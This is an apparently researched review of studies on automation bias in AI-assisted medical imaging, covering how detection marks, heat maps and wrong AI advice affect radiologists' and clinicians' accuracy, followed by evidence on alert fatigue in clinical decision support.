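The radiologists became better at separating cancers from healthy cases, as measured by AUC, although the changes in sensitivity and specificity could be due to chance. AUC uses the radiologists' graded suspicion, so it can rise when they become more certain about a cancer they would have recalled anyway.

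Coverage, the share of the breast within 2.5 degrees of a fixation (measured as an angle from the eye), fell by about a seventh with AI. Even unaided, the radiologists looked closely at only about a ninth of the breast, so they presumably checked most of the tissue with peripheral vision. They did not look at the lesion any sooner when it was marked. The clearest change was an extra second spent examining the lesion, which could help them decide whether it was cancer.

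Gommers and colleagues interpret the narrower search as more efficient. If the software has marked the only cancer, another look at healthy tissue adds nothing, and the radiologist can concentrate on the area that needs a decision. The narrower search becomes risky when the software has missed a cancer, even if it marked another, because the radiologist then puts less effort into tissue she needed to examine. She cannot tell from the screen whether the software has missed one.

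The average results do not show how often the narrower search does harm, because they combine marked and unmarked cancers. At 95.2% sensitivity, one of the settings in the FDA's file, Transpara 2.1.0 would leave only about 4 of 75 cancers unmarked. Radiologists could have missed half of those because of the marks and still done better overall with the software.

### Cancers that the AI missed

To measure that loss, researchers need a test set with many cancers that the software missed. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) assembled one and gave it to 10 readers from the British screening programme with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, the same cases with Lunit's software, which marked every region with a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100. The full study appeared in *Radiology* in July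 2026.

The set contained 40 cases with cancer, of which the software had missed 14. Of the 20 cases without cancer, 14 had a false mark.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median sensitivity on the 14 cancers the AI missed | 71% | 39% |
| Median specificity on the 14 healthy cases with a false mark | 21% | 39% |
| Fixations per second on the missed cancers | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Length of a fixation on the falsely marked cases | 0.56 s | 0.54 s |

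All four differences were statistically significant. The drop in sensitivity means a typical reader found about 10 of the 14 missed cancers without the software, but only 5 or 6 with it. The readers were experienced specialists who had seen the same images before.

Sources disagree about which cases had shorter fixations. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* says readers had shorter fixations on cancers the AI had missed. The conference abstract by Taib and colleagues instead reports shorter fixations for falsely marked cases. A passage from the *Radiology* paper, quoted in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), likewise describes a quicker and more superficial review of false marks. The abstract and the paper should take precedence because they are the researchers' own accounts.

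In the quoted passages, Taib and colleagues link the undetected cancers to reduced search effort. This is probably not the full explanation, because gaze changed so little. The fixation rate fell by 0.03 per second, or about one fixation in a 30-second reading, while sensitivity fell by 32 percentage points. Losing one fixation could make a reader miss a cancer if it would have landed there, but the fixation rate does not show where readers looked. The readers may well have looked at many of these cancers and dismissed them because the software had not marked them.

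### What the order and the case mix could explain

Every reader worked without AI first, so something other than the software may have changed between the two rounds. Practice alone should have improved sensitivity, which makes the drop more surprising. But the readers could have become more reluctant to recall women in the second round, having recalled a very large share of the healthy cases in the first. That would lower sensitivity and raise specificity, and the table shows both changes.

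According to the passage quoted by Hall, the readers' gaze changed only on cases where the AI was wrong. This counts against a general change between rounds, which should have affected the other cases as well. The evidence is not conclusive, because only six cases were healthy and unmarked, and readers can become more reluctant to recall women without any change in their gaze.

The higher specificity may reflect the low scores attached to many of the marks rather than good judgement. AuntMinnie shows a normal mammogram on which the software placed three marks, two with scores of 35% and one with 10%. Six of the 10 readers wrongly marked something for recall without AI, and two did so with it. A reader who was already worried about an area could take a score of 10% as reassurance. If so, deferring to the software helped readers with healthy cases but also made them worse at finding cancers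 it had missed.

False marks sometimes make readers more suspicious instead of reassuring them. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found this effect mainly among inexperienced readers, who rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI but only 7 of 30 with a false mark. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable in both conditions.

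Median reading time in the British study also rose with the number of marks, from 25 seconds with none to 34 seconds with four or more. Readers may have spent the extra time on the marks, but images with many marks are probably also harder to read. The figures cannot show whether the marks led readers to spend less time on the rest of the image.

The case mix limits what the 32-point drop means for screening. The AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases by design. It had missed 35% of the cancers in the set, which is far more than good software misses in practice. The break-even calculation shows how much this matters. If readers lose 32 points on every cancer the software misses, the gain they need on marked cancers to make up for it is:

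| Share of cancers the software marks | Gain needed on marked cancers |
|---|---|
| 65% (as in the test set) | 17.2 points |
| 80% | 8.0 points |
| 95% | 1.7 points |

Radiologists using very good software could therefore find more cancers in total even if they often overlooked unmarked ones, but they would miss cancers in some women whom they would have diagnosed without the software.

The drop might also be a different size in practice. Two thirds of the test cases had cancer, and readers who expect cancer tend to keep searching, so they might neglect unmarked areas more in real screening. The readers also had little experience of using AI. With more experience, they might learn which cancers the software tends to miss, which could make the drop smaller, or trust the software more because it is usually right, which could make the drop larger.

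### When marks widen the search

In the chest X-ray study by Matsumoto and colleagues, the radiologists looked at more of the image when boxes were visible. On X-rays with a correctly marked lesion, the share of the lungs they looked at rose by 10.5 percentage points. They also looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner and for 1.3 seconds longer. The researchers describe this as finding the lesion fast and then checking thoroughly.

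This result seems to contradict the narrower search in mammography. However, the gaze analysis covered only the 96 X-rays on which the box was correct, so it does not show how boxes affect the search of images with an unmarked lesion. The radiologists always read with the boxes first, so they may have searched less without them because the task had become familiar. Gaze data were also missing for part of the later session, so the comparison used about 77% of the marked X-rays for one radiologist and 98% for another.

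Comparing each radiologist's gaze with the number of unmarked lesions they found shows why coverage on marked images can be misleading. In the table, the first figure is without boxes and the second is with them. Reading times and coverage are medians for the correctly marked X-rays.

| | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time | 10.2 → 14.6 s | 4.4 → 5.2 s | 8.6 → 13.2 s |
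| Lung coverage | 68% → 86% | 47% → 53% | 62% → 74% |
| Unmarked lesions found (of 12) | 7 → 8 | 8 → 2 | 5 → 7 |

Radiologist 2 also covered more of the lungs on marked images when boxes were visible, but missed most of the lesions that had no box. This radiologist was by far the fastest of the three and covered the least of the lungs with boxes on the screen. The two who took several seconds longer with the boxes did not lose unmarked lesions. Three radiologists are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests that those who use a mark to finish sooner may be at greater risk of missing unmarked lesions than those who use it as a starting point.

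A study of CT colonography, in which radiologists inspect the inside of the bowel on computed tomography images, also found that marks drew attention to the right place. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) reports that Emma Helbren and colleagues showed 42 readers videos simulating a flight through the bowel. They made two versions of each of 15 examinations, all containing one polyp, with CAD marks in one version and none in the other.

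The readers identified 87% of the polyps with marks, compared with 74% when no marks were shown. They also looked at the polyp slightly sooner, after a median of 0.48 seconds instead of 0.58. Speed matters more here than on a still image because a polyp soon passes out of view.

The marks could also distract readers, particularly the 25 who were inexperienced, and hold their attention before and after the polyp came into view. Each video had only one polyp, so the experiment could not test whether a mark on one polyp would make readers miss another beside it, a possibility that Helbren and colleagues raise. Steve Halligan, one of the researchers, told AuntMinnieEurope that the results were a reason to stay vigilant when using CAD, not to abandon it.

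### Why the results differ

The studies conflict less when marked and unmarked lesions are considered separately. Correctly placed marks helped readers find polyps and lung lesions. The large drops in detection were for unmarked targets, both in the laboratory and among the British screening readers. The same radiologist could show both effects. Gommers and colleagues averaged over marked and unmarked cancers in their mammography study, which could hide a loss on the unmarked ones.

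The opposite changes in coverage probably stem more from reading time and how coverage was measured. Reading time barely changed in the mammography study, while the radiologists reading chest X-rays took 4.9 seconds longer with boxes, a large increase on readings that often lasted under 10 seconds, so they could examine the lesion for longer and still look around more. Matsumoto and colleagues also counted every part of the lung that the gaze path crossed, so a longer reading would tend to raise coverage automatically. The mammography study counted only tissue close to a fixation.

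Coverage is an indirect measure of neglect. A radiologist can cover less of the breast and miss nothing, or look directly at an unmarked cancer and dismiss it. The experiments with lay volunteers suggest that people miss targets both by searching incompletely and by dismissing what they have looked at, and that incomplete searching matters most when a target is hard to spot. It remains unclear how much each contributes to the cancers radiologists miss. To find out, researchers would need to record whether radiologists fixated on each lesion they missed, and compare the same lesions with and without a mark in random order.

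They would also need a more realistic share of healthy cases. Half of the images in the mammography study showed disease, and so did two thirds of those in the British and chest X-ray studies. In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Jeremy Wolfe, a co-author of the letter experiments, says about 0.4% of North American screening examinations show cancer. He notes that even if software removed half of the examinations before anyone read them, only about 0.8% of the rest would show cancer, and that misses increase as disease becomes rarer.

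In a fully realistic test, a radiologist would have to read nearly 12,000 mammograms to encounter 14 cancers that the software had missed. This assumes that 6 in 1,000 women have cancer and that the software misses one in five cancers.

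## Do highlights help clinicians reject wrong AI advice?

Supporters and critics of highlights disagree most sharply about what happens when the software is wrong. Supporters expect a highlight in an irrelevant place to expose the error. For example, if software reports pneumonia but its heat map is hottest over the patient's shoulder, the doctor has a reason to doubt the diagnosis. Critics expect any highlight to make the answer more convincing, because doctors take it as a sign that the software had grounds for its answer. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) note in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that an apparent explanation can raise trust in AI even when its content is random.

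### What each side predicts

The two sides predict different results for an experiment with three arms: no AI, the AI's answer alone, and the AI's answer with a highlight. The table shows how each side expects adding the highlight to change accuracy compared with the AI's answer alone.

| | Supporters | Critics |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, highlight in the right place | Higher accuracy | Higher accuracy, because readers agree more |
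| Wrong answer, highlight in a senseless place | Higher accuracy | Lower accuracy |
| Wrong answer, highlight in a plausible place | Little change | Lower accuracy |

An average over all cases is of little use here, because only the cases where the AI was wrong can show which of the two views is right. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans under each of three conditions. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The 0.8-point gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

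If the gain was real and the AI was right on 90% of the scans, the 0.8-point average could have come from either of two patterns. The heat map might have added 2 points when the AI was right and subtracted 10 when it was wrong, as critics would expect. Or it might have changed nothing when the AI was right and added 8 points when it was wrong, as supporters would hope.

### Wrong advice without a highlight

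A highlight can rescue a decision only if wrong advice does damage in the first place. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured that damage in 2023 with 27 radiologists, who rated mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, where a higher category generally means a stronger suspicion of cancer. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. In the main set of 40, the researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly:

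| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct. Experience made a large difference only when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced radiologists then got more than half of the mammograms wrong. RSNA, which published the study in its journal *Radiology*, concluded that wrong advice could seriously impair radiologists at every level of expertise.

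The experiment had no arm without AI. Correct suggestions may have raised the figures in the middle column, so the 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists probably overstates how much wrong suggestions worsened their performance compared with working alone. The correct and wrong suggestions also came with different mammograms.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) tested residents who received a numerical risk estimate and a sentence interpreting it. The study counted only errors large enough to move a case between the benign, intermediate and malignant categories. On malignant cases, wrong advice nearly halved the accuracy of residents early in their training, while the accuracy of advanced residents held steady. Experience protected these residents better than it protected the radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues,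 but neither group had a highlight to check.

### Biased AI with and without heat maps

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues came closest to the three-arm experiment in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023). They recruited 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who care for inpatients in 13 American states. These clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term narrowing of the airways) was a cause.

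Each clinician judged two patients without AI, as a baseline, and six more with an AI model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. The explanations were heat maps on the X-ray.

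Baseline accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how far each kind of support moved it.

| | Change from baseline, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Standard AI, prediction only | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard AI, prediction and heat map | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased AI, prediction only | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased AI, prediction and heat map | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, roughly half of their advantage over guessing. Clinicians made three judgements per patient, and tossing a coin for each would have scored about 50%.

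The heat maps did not prevent the biased model from harming clinicians' decisions. With that model, clinicians who saw the maps did 2.3 points better than those who saw the prediction alone. This would undo about a fifth of the harm, but the difference was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). The maps may have made decisions slightly worse or undone almost two thirds of the harm, but undoing all of it lies well outside that interval.

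The critics' prediction did not come true either, since the estimate points towards a small benefit. With the standard model, the maps also seemed to add about 1.5 points, though the two intervals overlap so much that chance could explain it. Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians struggle to spot biases in AI diagnostic model despite explanatory data* reports the gains of 2.9 points without the maps and 4.4 points with them, but not the difference, which is the estimated effect of the maps.

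The result weakens the case for highlights because some of the maps pointed at something irrelevant, which is when supporters expect a highlight to help. For patients over 80, for example, the explanations showed that a biased model was relying on low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Low bone density is common in old age and does not explain why a patient cannot breathe.

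Jabbour told the University of Michigan that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. Both are hard when a heat map highlights bone. A blurred patch over the ribs also covers lung tissue, so a clinician could mistake what it points to, as with the chest drains. A clinician who sees that the patch follows the bone still has to know that this is a reason to distrust the prediction. The clinicians in the study were also not radiologists, and they had to weigh symptoms and laboratory results alongside the image.

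### When the explanation is right or wrong

Jabbour and colleagues varied whether clinicians saw a heat map, but they averaged the results over the biased predictions, so we can't tell whether good and bad maps had different effects. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) rated each explanation separately from the answer it came with. Their participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists.

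Each participant judged 80 X-rays online. Every X-ray came with one finding suggested by AI, such as "pneumonia", and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The suggestion appeared alone for 20 X-rays, with a Grad-CAM heat map for 20, with a written explanation for 20 and with both for 20. The researchers told participants that each format came from a different AI model, although all four used the same image classifier. They selected the cases so that 70% of the suggestions were right.

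Three radiologists judged beforehand whether each suggestion was right and rated, on a seven-point scale, how much of each explanation was clinically correct. Kayser and colleagues used these judgements to sort the explanations into four kinds, with the middle rating dividing poor explanations from good ones.

| | AI wrong | AI right |
|---|---|---|
| Poor explanation | Revealing: it may expose the error | Confusing: it may cast doubt on a sound answer |
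| Good explanation | Misleading: it may lend support to the error | Convincing: it supports a sound answer |

An AI can easily produce a good explanation for a wrong answer. In one case the AI wrongly suggested alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the air sacs of the lung), but its explanations received high ratings. A map can correctly highlight an abnormal patch of lung while the software mislabels it.

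Averaged across all cases, the four conditions did not differ significantly. When the researchers split the cases, heat maps helped or harmed depending on how they matched the answer. Participants were 4.9 percentage points less accurate with a misleading or confusing heat map than without an explanation (p < 0.05). These results back both the supporters' claim that readers respond to the quality of a highlight and the critics' claim that a plausible highlight makes a wrong answer harder to reject.

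Clinicians did best with a heat map and text together when the explanation matched the answer, meaning that it was either revealing or convincing. Kayser and colleagues report the gain over no explanation as 4.3 points in one place and 6.3 in another. The combination also beat the heat map alone by 4.5 points, so even if the higher figure is right, a matching heat map alone added only about 2 points over no explanation.

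If a matching map adds 2 points and a mismatched one subtracts 5, as these figures suggest, then maps help overall only when more than five in seven (71%) match. This estimate is rough because it rests on small differences between subsets of 80 cases. The researchers also could not randomly assign the quality of an explanation, so the X-rays that produced misleading maps may have been harder to read for other reasons.

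When the AI was wrong, participants who saw only a written explanation were 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only a heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. When the wrong answer came with good text, participants agreed with it 10.1 points more often than they did without an explanation. They also accepted right answers more readily when the text was poor, so the text's fluency seems to have influenced them more than its content.

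On average, participants ranked the text-only model highest, even though that format had misled them, and the heat-map model lowest, below the model that gave no explanations. They also judged the heat-map model 17% less accurate than the text model, although the two were equally accurate. An unconvincing heat map may annoy readers but still protect them, because it leaves them more willing to disagree with the AI.

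### A heat map first, then a wrong verdict

Rainey and colleagues showed radiographers and students a heat map before giving them the AI's conclusion, and the map lowered their accuracy on examinations with an abnormality. The same data can be split by whether the AI was right.

| | Unaided | After the heat map | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, all participants | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
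| AI wrong, all participants | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| AI wrong, students | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| AI wrong, qualified radiographers | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8 points in total, 3.5 of them at the heat-map stage. The critics predicted a fall, but participants saw the map before they knew the verdict, so it cannot have lowered their accuracy by making the verdict more convincing. It may have drawn them to the wrong part of the bone. Chance could also explain the fall, because Rainey and colleagues found statistically significant changes only when the AI was right and on examinations with an abnormality.

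Accuracy fell by another 1.3 points after participants saw the wrong verdict. Supporters of highlights would have expected it to hold steady or rise, because participants had already seen the map of what the model highlighted. No group saw the verdict without the map, so we can't tell whether the map made the drop smaller.

Participants were well placed to reject these verdicts because, unaided, they were more accurate on the examinations that the AI got wrong than on those it got right. They also noticed that the software was poor, since trust in it fell during the study from 4.1 to 3.4 out of 5 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among radiographers. Yet the wrong output lowered students' accuracy by 9.6 points. Readers can distrust a system in general without knowing which of its answers to reject.

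In one case the AI missed an abnormality and reported 99.3% confidence in its wrong answer. A heat map is little help in catching such an error. If software reports a fracture, the reader can check whether the highlighted spot is broken, but if it reports no abnormality, no single spot on the image can confirm that.

### False marks that resemble disease

Detection marks are a simpler case of the same issue, because each mark is a claim that a reader can check. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine radiologists searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall). Half the scans had at least one false mark. Each row of the table covers 30 readings of falsely marked vessels by three radiologists.

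| | Rated as certainly free of an aneurysm, without AI → with AI | Follow-up scan with MRI recommended, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 → 7 | 9 → 21 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 → 14 | 7 → 9 |
| Very experienced | 19 → 19 | 8 → 6 |

All ten false marks lay on harmless features of the arteries: five loops, three funnel-shaped widenings where a branch begins, and two small penetrating vessels. An aneurysm could plausibly occur in such places, so radiologists could not tell from a mark's position that it was false and had to recognise the structure underneath. The very experienced readers were neuroradiologists, who specialise in images of the brain, and the novices had at most a year of experience in that field.

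The novices' sensitivity for aneurysms also rose with the software, from 69% to 100%. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, although with so few patients the drop was not statistically significant. Readers who became more willing to believe any mark would likewise report more true findings and more false ones.

The study's design encouraged readers to believe the AI. The researchers first showed them five correct examples to build trust, and told them to look at the marks before the original scan. Two radiologists also said they would feel obliged to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it. In that case, the patient would get an extra scan even though the doctor had recognized the AI's error.

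The very experienced readers were far better at resisting false marks than the very experienced readers in the study by Dratsch and colleagues were at resisting wrong BI-RADS categories. A specialist can examine the marked spot on a vessel, whereas a BI-RADS category sums up a judgement with less clear boundaries. The difference favours the supporters of highlights, but the software, organ and task also differed, and three readers is a small sample. The aneurysm study also had no arm in which readers were told that the AI suspected an aneurysm but not shown where.

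### Altered mammography advice in Milan

The best result for supporters of highlights comes from an experiment at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026). Filippo Pesapane and colleagues asked six breast radiologists to read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They read unaided, then with an AI recommendation, then with the recommendation and a Grad-CAM heat map. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers moved 30% of the recommendations by one category, making them wrong but not obviously so.

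The radiologist saw the recommendation before deciding in half of the altered cases and after a first reading in the other half.

| | AI recommendation alone | With heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice shown first: radiologist followed it | 36.1% (65 of 180) | 17.8% (32 of 180) |
| Wrong advice shown second: radiologist switched to it | 33.9% (61 of 180) | 17.2% (31 of 180) |

Adding heat maps roughly halved how often radiologists followed wrong AI advice. When the advice was shown first, the rate among the least experienced radiologists fell from 41.7% to 20.0%. The most experienced followed wrong advice 30.0% of the time without the maps and still did so in about one case in six with them.

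The effect is smaller in the researchers' adjusted model, where the odds of following wrong advice shown first fell to 0.56 times their previous level (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.71). That would lower a rate of 36.1% to about 24%, which is still a substantial benefit and much larger than anything Jabbour and colleagues found.

The order of the readings may explain part of this result, because the heat maps always came last. By then the radiologists had read every mammogram twice and spent a whole session with advice that was often wrong. They may have become better at reading these cases or warier of the software. AuntMinnieEurope also notes that half of the mammograms showed cancer and that the 30% error rate is far higher than that of a system in clinical use.

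More importantly, the researchers created the errors by changing the model's recommendations afterwards. If they left the heat maps unchanged, each map still reflected the original recommendation, which was usually better than the one on the screen. A brightly highlighted area beside a reassuring category would then have shown the radiologist that something was wrong. When a real model makes a mistake, the recommendation and the heat map come from the same faulty computation, so the map would not contradict the recommendation in this way, and the benefit in practice could be much smaller.

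This would also explain how the maps could help at all. Changing a recommendation by one category does not move the suspicious spot, so its location alone could not have revealed the error.

### When readers can detect a wrong highlight

A highlight can reveal that the AI's answer is wrong only if the highlight is in the wrong place and the clinician knows where it should be. In these experiments, only some of the AI's errors came with misplaced highlights.

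| Error | Example | What the reader needs to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| The model relied on something irrelevant | Heat over bone in a patient with respiratory failure | Knowledge of where the disease appears, and of what a heat map means |
| The software took a harmless structure for disease | Mark on a loop in an artery | Ability to tell the structure from disease |
| The software found the right spot but misjudged it | Mammogram rated one category too high | Her own judgement of the tissue, since the location is correct |
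| The software missed the disease | Unmarked cancer | A search of her own, since there is no mark to check |

Supporters hope that clinicians will reject wrong advice when the AI highlights an irrelevant location, but the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues shows that even these highlights can go unnoticed. In the experiment by Kayser and colleagues, readers did better when the maps for wrong answers were poor, so it is possible to notice a bad map without specialist training. Much may depend on how far the highlight is from anywhere the disease could be. Recognizing a misplaced highlight takes no expertise when it is outside the body, but a good deal when it is over the ribs.

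When the software is wrong but marks a believable spot, a highlight offers much less protection. In the Johns Hopkins experiment, physicians who saw boxes usually failed to reject wrong advice. The problem is worse when the software misses a cancer, because clinicians can take the absence of a mark as evidence that nothing is there. This seems to have happened to the British screening readers whom Taib and colleagues tested.

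Expertise supplies the second condition, so highlights should protect specialists most and novices least. The aneurysm study fits that expectation, but in the Milan study the least experienced radiologists improved the most. However, there were only two of them, and they had the most room to improve.

Misplaced highlights must also be rare when the AI is right, or readers who treat them as a sign of error will reject many correct answers. In the CheXlocalize tests, for example, a doctor who rejected the model's detection of a pacemaker or tube whenever the hottest point of the heat map missed the device would have rejected most of the model's correct detections of such devices.

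## Do highlights cause alert fatigue?

Clinicians who see many wrong highlights may gradually stop paying attention to the correct ones. Most research on this problem concerns the software doctors use to prescribe drugs and keep patients' records. This software shows alerts, such as warnings about dangerous drug interactions and reminders that a patient is due for a vaccination. Doctors dismiss most of these alerts, but that alone doesn't show that they have alert fatigue.

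### How researchers measure alert fatigue

Researchers often blame alert fatigue but seldom measure it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that stated how it measured fatigue, which was by counting alerts. Ten of the 22 reported override rates, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate. *Design and implementation of Electronic Health Record Computerised Decision Support System (CDSS)* (Chen, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 106 randomised trials and found that about 15% of those using alerts measured fatigue in any way.

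The number of alerts is a poor measure of alert fatigue because clinicians can see many more alerts without changing what they do. *A Closer Look at the "Right" Format for Clinical Decision Support* describes an alert in a record system that appeared 1.12 times per patient before a redesign and 4.92 times after. Clinicians clicked its link 0.67 times per patient in both periods. Clicks per appearance therefore fell from about 0.60 to 0.14 because the alert appeared more often, not because clinicians used the link less.

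Ray and colleagues propose a stricter measure. They would diagnose alert fatigue when appropriate responses show a statistically significant and sustained fall from an established baseline, after researchers account for other influences, such as a busy season. They call the proposal hypothetical and say it still needs testing. Someone must also judge which responses were appropriate, which is expensive. The measure works best for new alerts, because the baseline at a hospital that has shown them for ten years may already include fatigue.

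### What a high override rate means

Clinicians override an estimated 79.8% of drug-interaction alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%), according to *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. The review is a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, but its estimate is in line with older work. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covered 23 studies of several kinds of drug alert and found override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%.

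Overriding alerts at such rates is reasonable when most of them are inappropriate. Pharmaceutical Press describes an emergency department where only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) were clinically appropriate. Staff overrode more than 90% of the alerts, and the researchers considered most of their responses appropriate. Poor alerts explain the high override rate in that department, and rested doctors would have overridden about as many.

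The override rate is also a poor measure of the danger to patients. In one outpatient study that Poly and colleagues include, doctors overrode 77.4% of allergy alerts and 60.2% of drug-interaction alerts. Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the interaction overrides. For every 100 alerts of each kind, doctors wrongly dismissed about 6 allergy alerts and 53 interaction alerts, even though they overrode allergy alerts more often.

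Ray and colleagues use the same study to argue that fatigue may not be why doctors dismiss alerts. Worn-out doctors should dismiss every kind of alert at a similar rate, but the rates ranged from 24% to 85% depending on the kind, so the doctors were evidently telling them apart. The doctors may have underestimated how serious the interactions were. If so, warning more clearly about severity would help more than reducing the number of alerts.

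The reasons doctors enter when they override an alert are also inconclusive. The most common is "will monitor". *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) cites a study that found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of the cases where prescribers had said they would monitor.

Even the basic count depends on the method. Some researchers count clicks on the "accept" button, while others check whether the prescription changed afterwards. Hussain and colleagues found three studies that had used both methods on the same alerts:

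| Study | Accepted, counting clicks | Accepted, counting changed prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| McCoy and colleagues | 18% | 47% |
| Woods and colleagues | 26% | 41% |
| Slight and colleagues | 40% | 66% |

If a doctor closes the warning and then lowers the dose, the alert counts as overridden under the first method and accepted under the second. The second method is also flawed, because she might have lowered the dose without the alert.

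### Repetition or workload

Alert fatigue has two common explanations. One is desensitisation, in which an alert loses its effect as the clinician sees it repeatedly. The other is information overload, which makes it hard to pick out the alerts that matter. A new design might help desensitised clinicians, but overloaded ones need fewer useless alerts or less work.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations with three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. They typically accepted about a fifth of the reminders and fewer than 1% of the drug alerts. Acceptance of drug alerts could hardly fall further, so the reminders provide the better test.

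| Possible cause | Acceptance of reminders |
|---|---|
| One more reminder per visit | 30% lower |
| Share of repeated reminders 5 percentage points higher | 10% lower |
| More visits per year | No clear difference |
| More time since a new reminder first appeared | No consistent fall |

The drop of 30% per extra reminder is steep enough for additional reminders to reduce the total number that clinicians accept. Suppose that clinicians accept 25% of reminders when they get three per visit. With four per visit they would accept 17.5%, and with five about 12%. The average number accepted per visit would fall from 0.75 to 0.70 and then to 0.61. This assumes that the extra reminders cause the drop, which the study can't prove. It compared different clinicians, and those who see more reminders may have patients with more complicated problems. One result suggests the opposite effect, because clinicians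 who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders.

The study found little evidence that workload alone causes alert fatigue. Clinicians with more visits per year were no less likely to accept reminders. However, annual visits are a crude measure of pressure, because a clinician with a high total may be constantly rushed or may just work more days.

Repetition seems to matter, but perhaps because repeated alerts carry little information. About a quarter of the reminders were repeats to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. Clinicians who had overridden the first reminder overrode 87.9% of the repeats, compared with 51.9% when they had accepted the first. They may have done so out of habit, or because the original reason still applied, since a patient who refused a vaccine in March may well refuse it in June. In the second case, repeats would lower the acceptance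 rate without causing fatigue.

Ancker and colleagues looked for desensitisation in six newly introduced reminders. Only one, for flu vaccination in patients over 65, showed an early peak followed by a fall, and late in the season more of these patients would already have had the vaccine elsewhere. In an earlier trial, doctors' responses to alerts about patients who might join a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. Six reminders are too few to rule desensitisation out. The clinicians in Ancker's study were also already getting more than 4,000 reminders a year, and the study could not show whether they were desensitised before the new ones arrived.

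When a hospital removes useless alerts, its override rate can fall even if clinicians respond to the remaining alerts as before, so a lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that alert fatigue has eased. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant drug alerts. Suppose pharmacists had overridden 93 of 100 alerts. If the hospital had then removed 50 that they always overrode, they would still have overridden 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%.

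### Whether better design helps

Most drug alerts are pop-ups that stop the doctor until she responds. Hussain and colleagues compared pop-ups with other designs across 22 studies that counted changed prescriptions. Doctors accepted 38.7% of the advice from pop-ups and 61.6% of that delivered in other ways (p = 0.026).

Sending the alert to a pharmacist, who then advised the doctor, was the only alternative that appeared to raise acceptance. Colour-coding alerts by risk, offering shortcuts for common corrections and requiring a reason for each override did not seem to help. Hussain and colleagues suggest that advice from a pharmacist is more tactful than a pop-up, and that doctors already rely on pharmacists for such advice. Pharmacists also filter out irrelevant alerts. If this filtering is the main reason acceptance rose, doctors accepted more advice because the advice was better, and the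 result is little evidence about fatigue. Only seven of the 22 studies tested an alternative, and four of those involved pharmacists.

In the American breast screening programme that McCabe and colleagues studied, specialist reviewers played a role much like the pharmacist's. They filtered out some of the software's false alarms before contacting the first radiologist, although she still saw the software's boxes.

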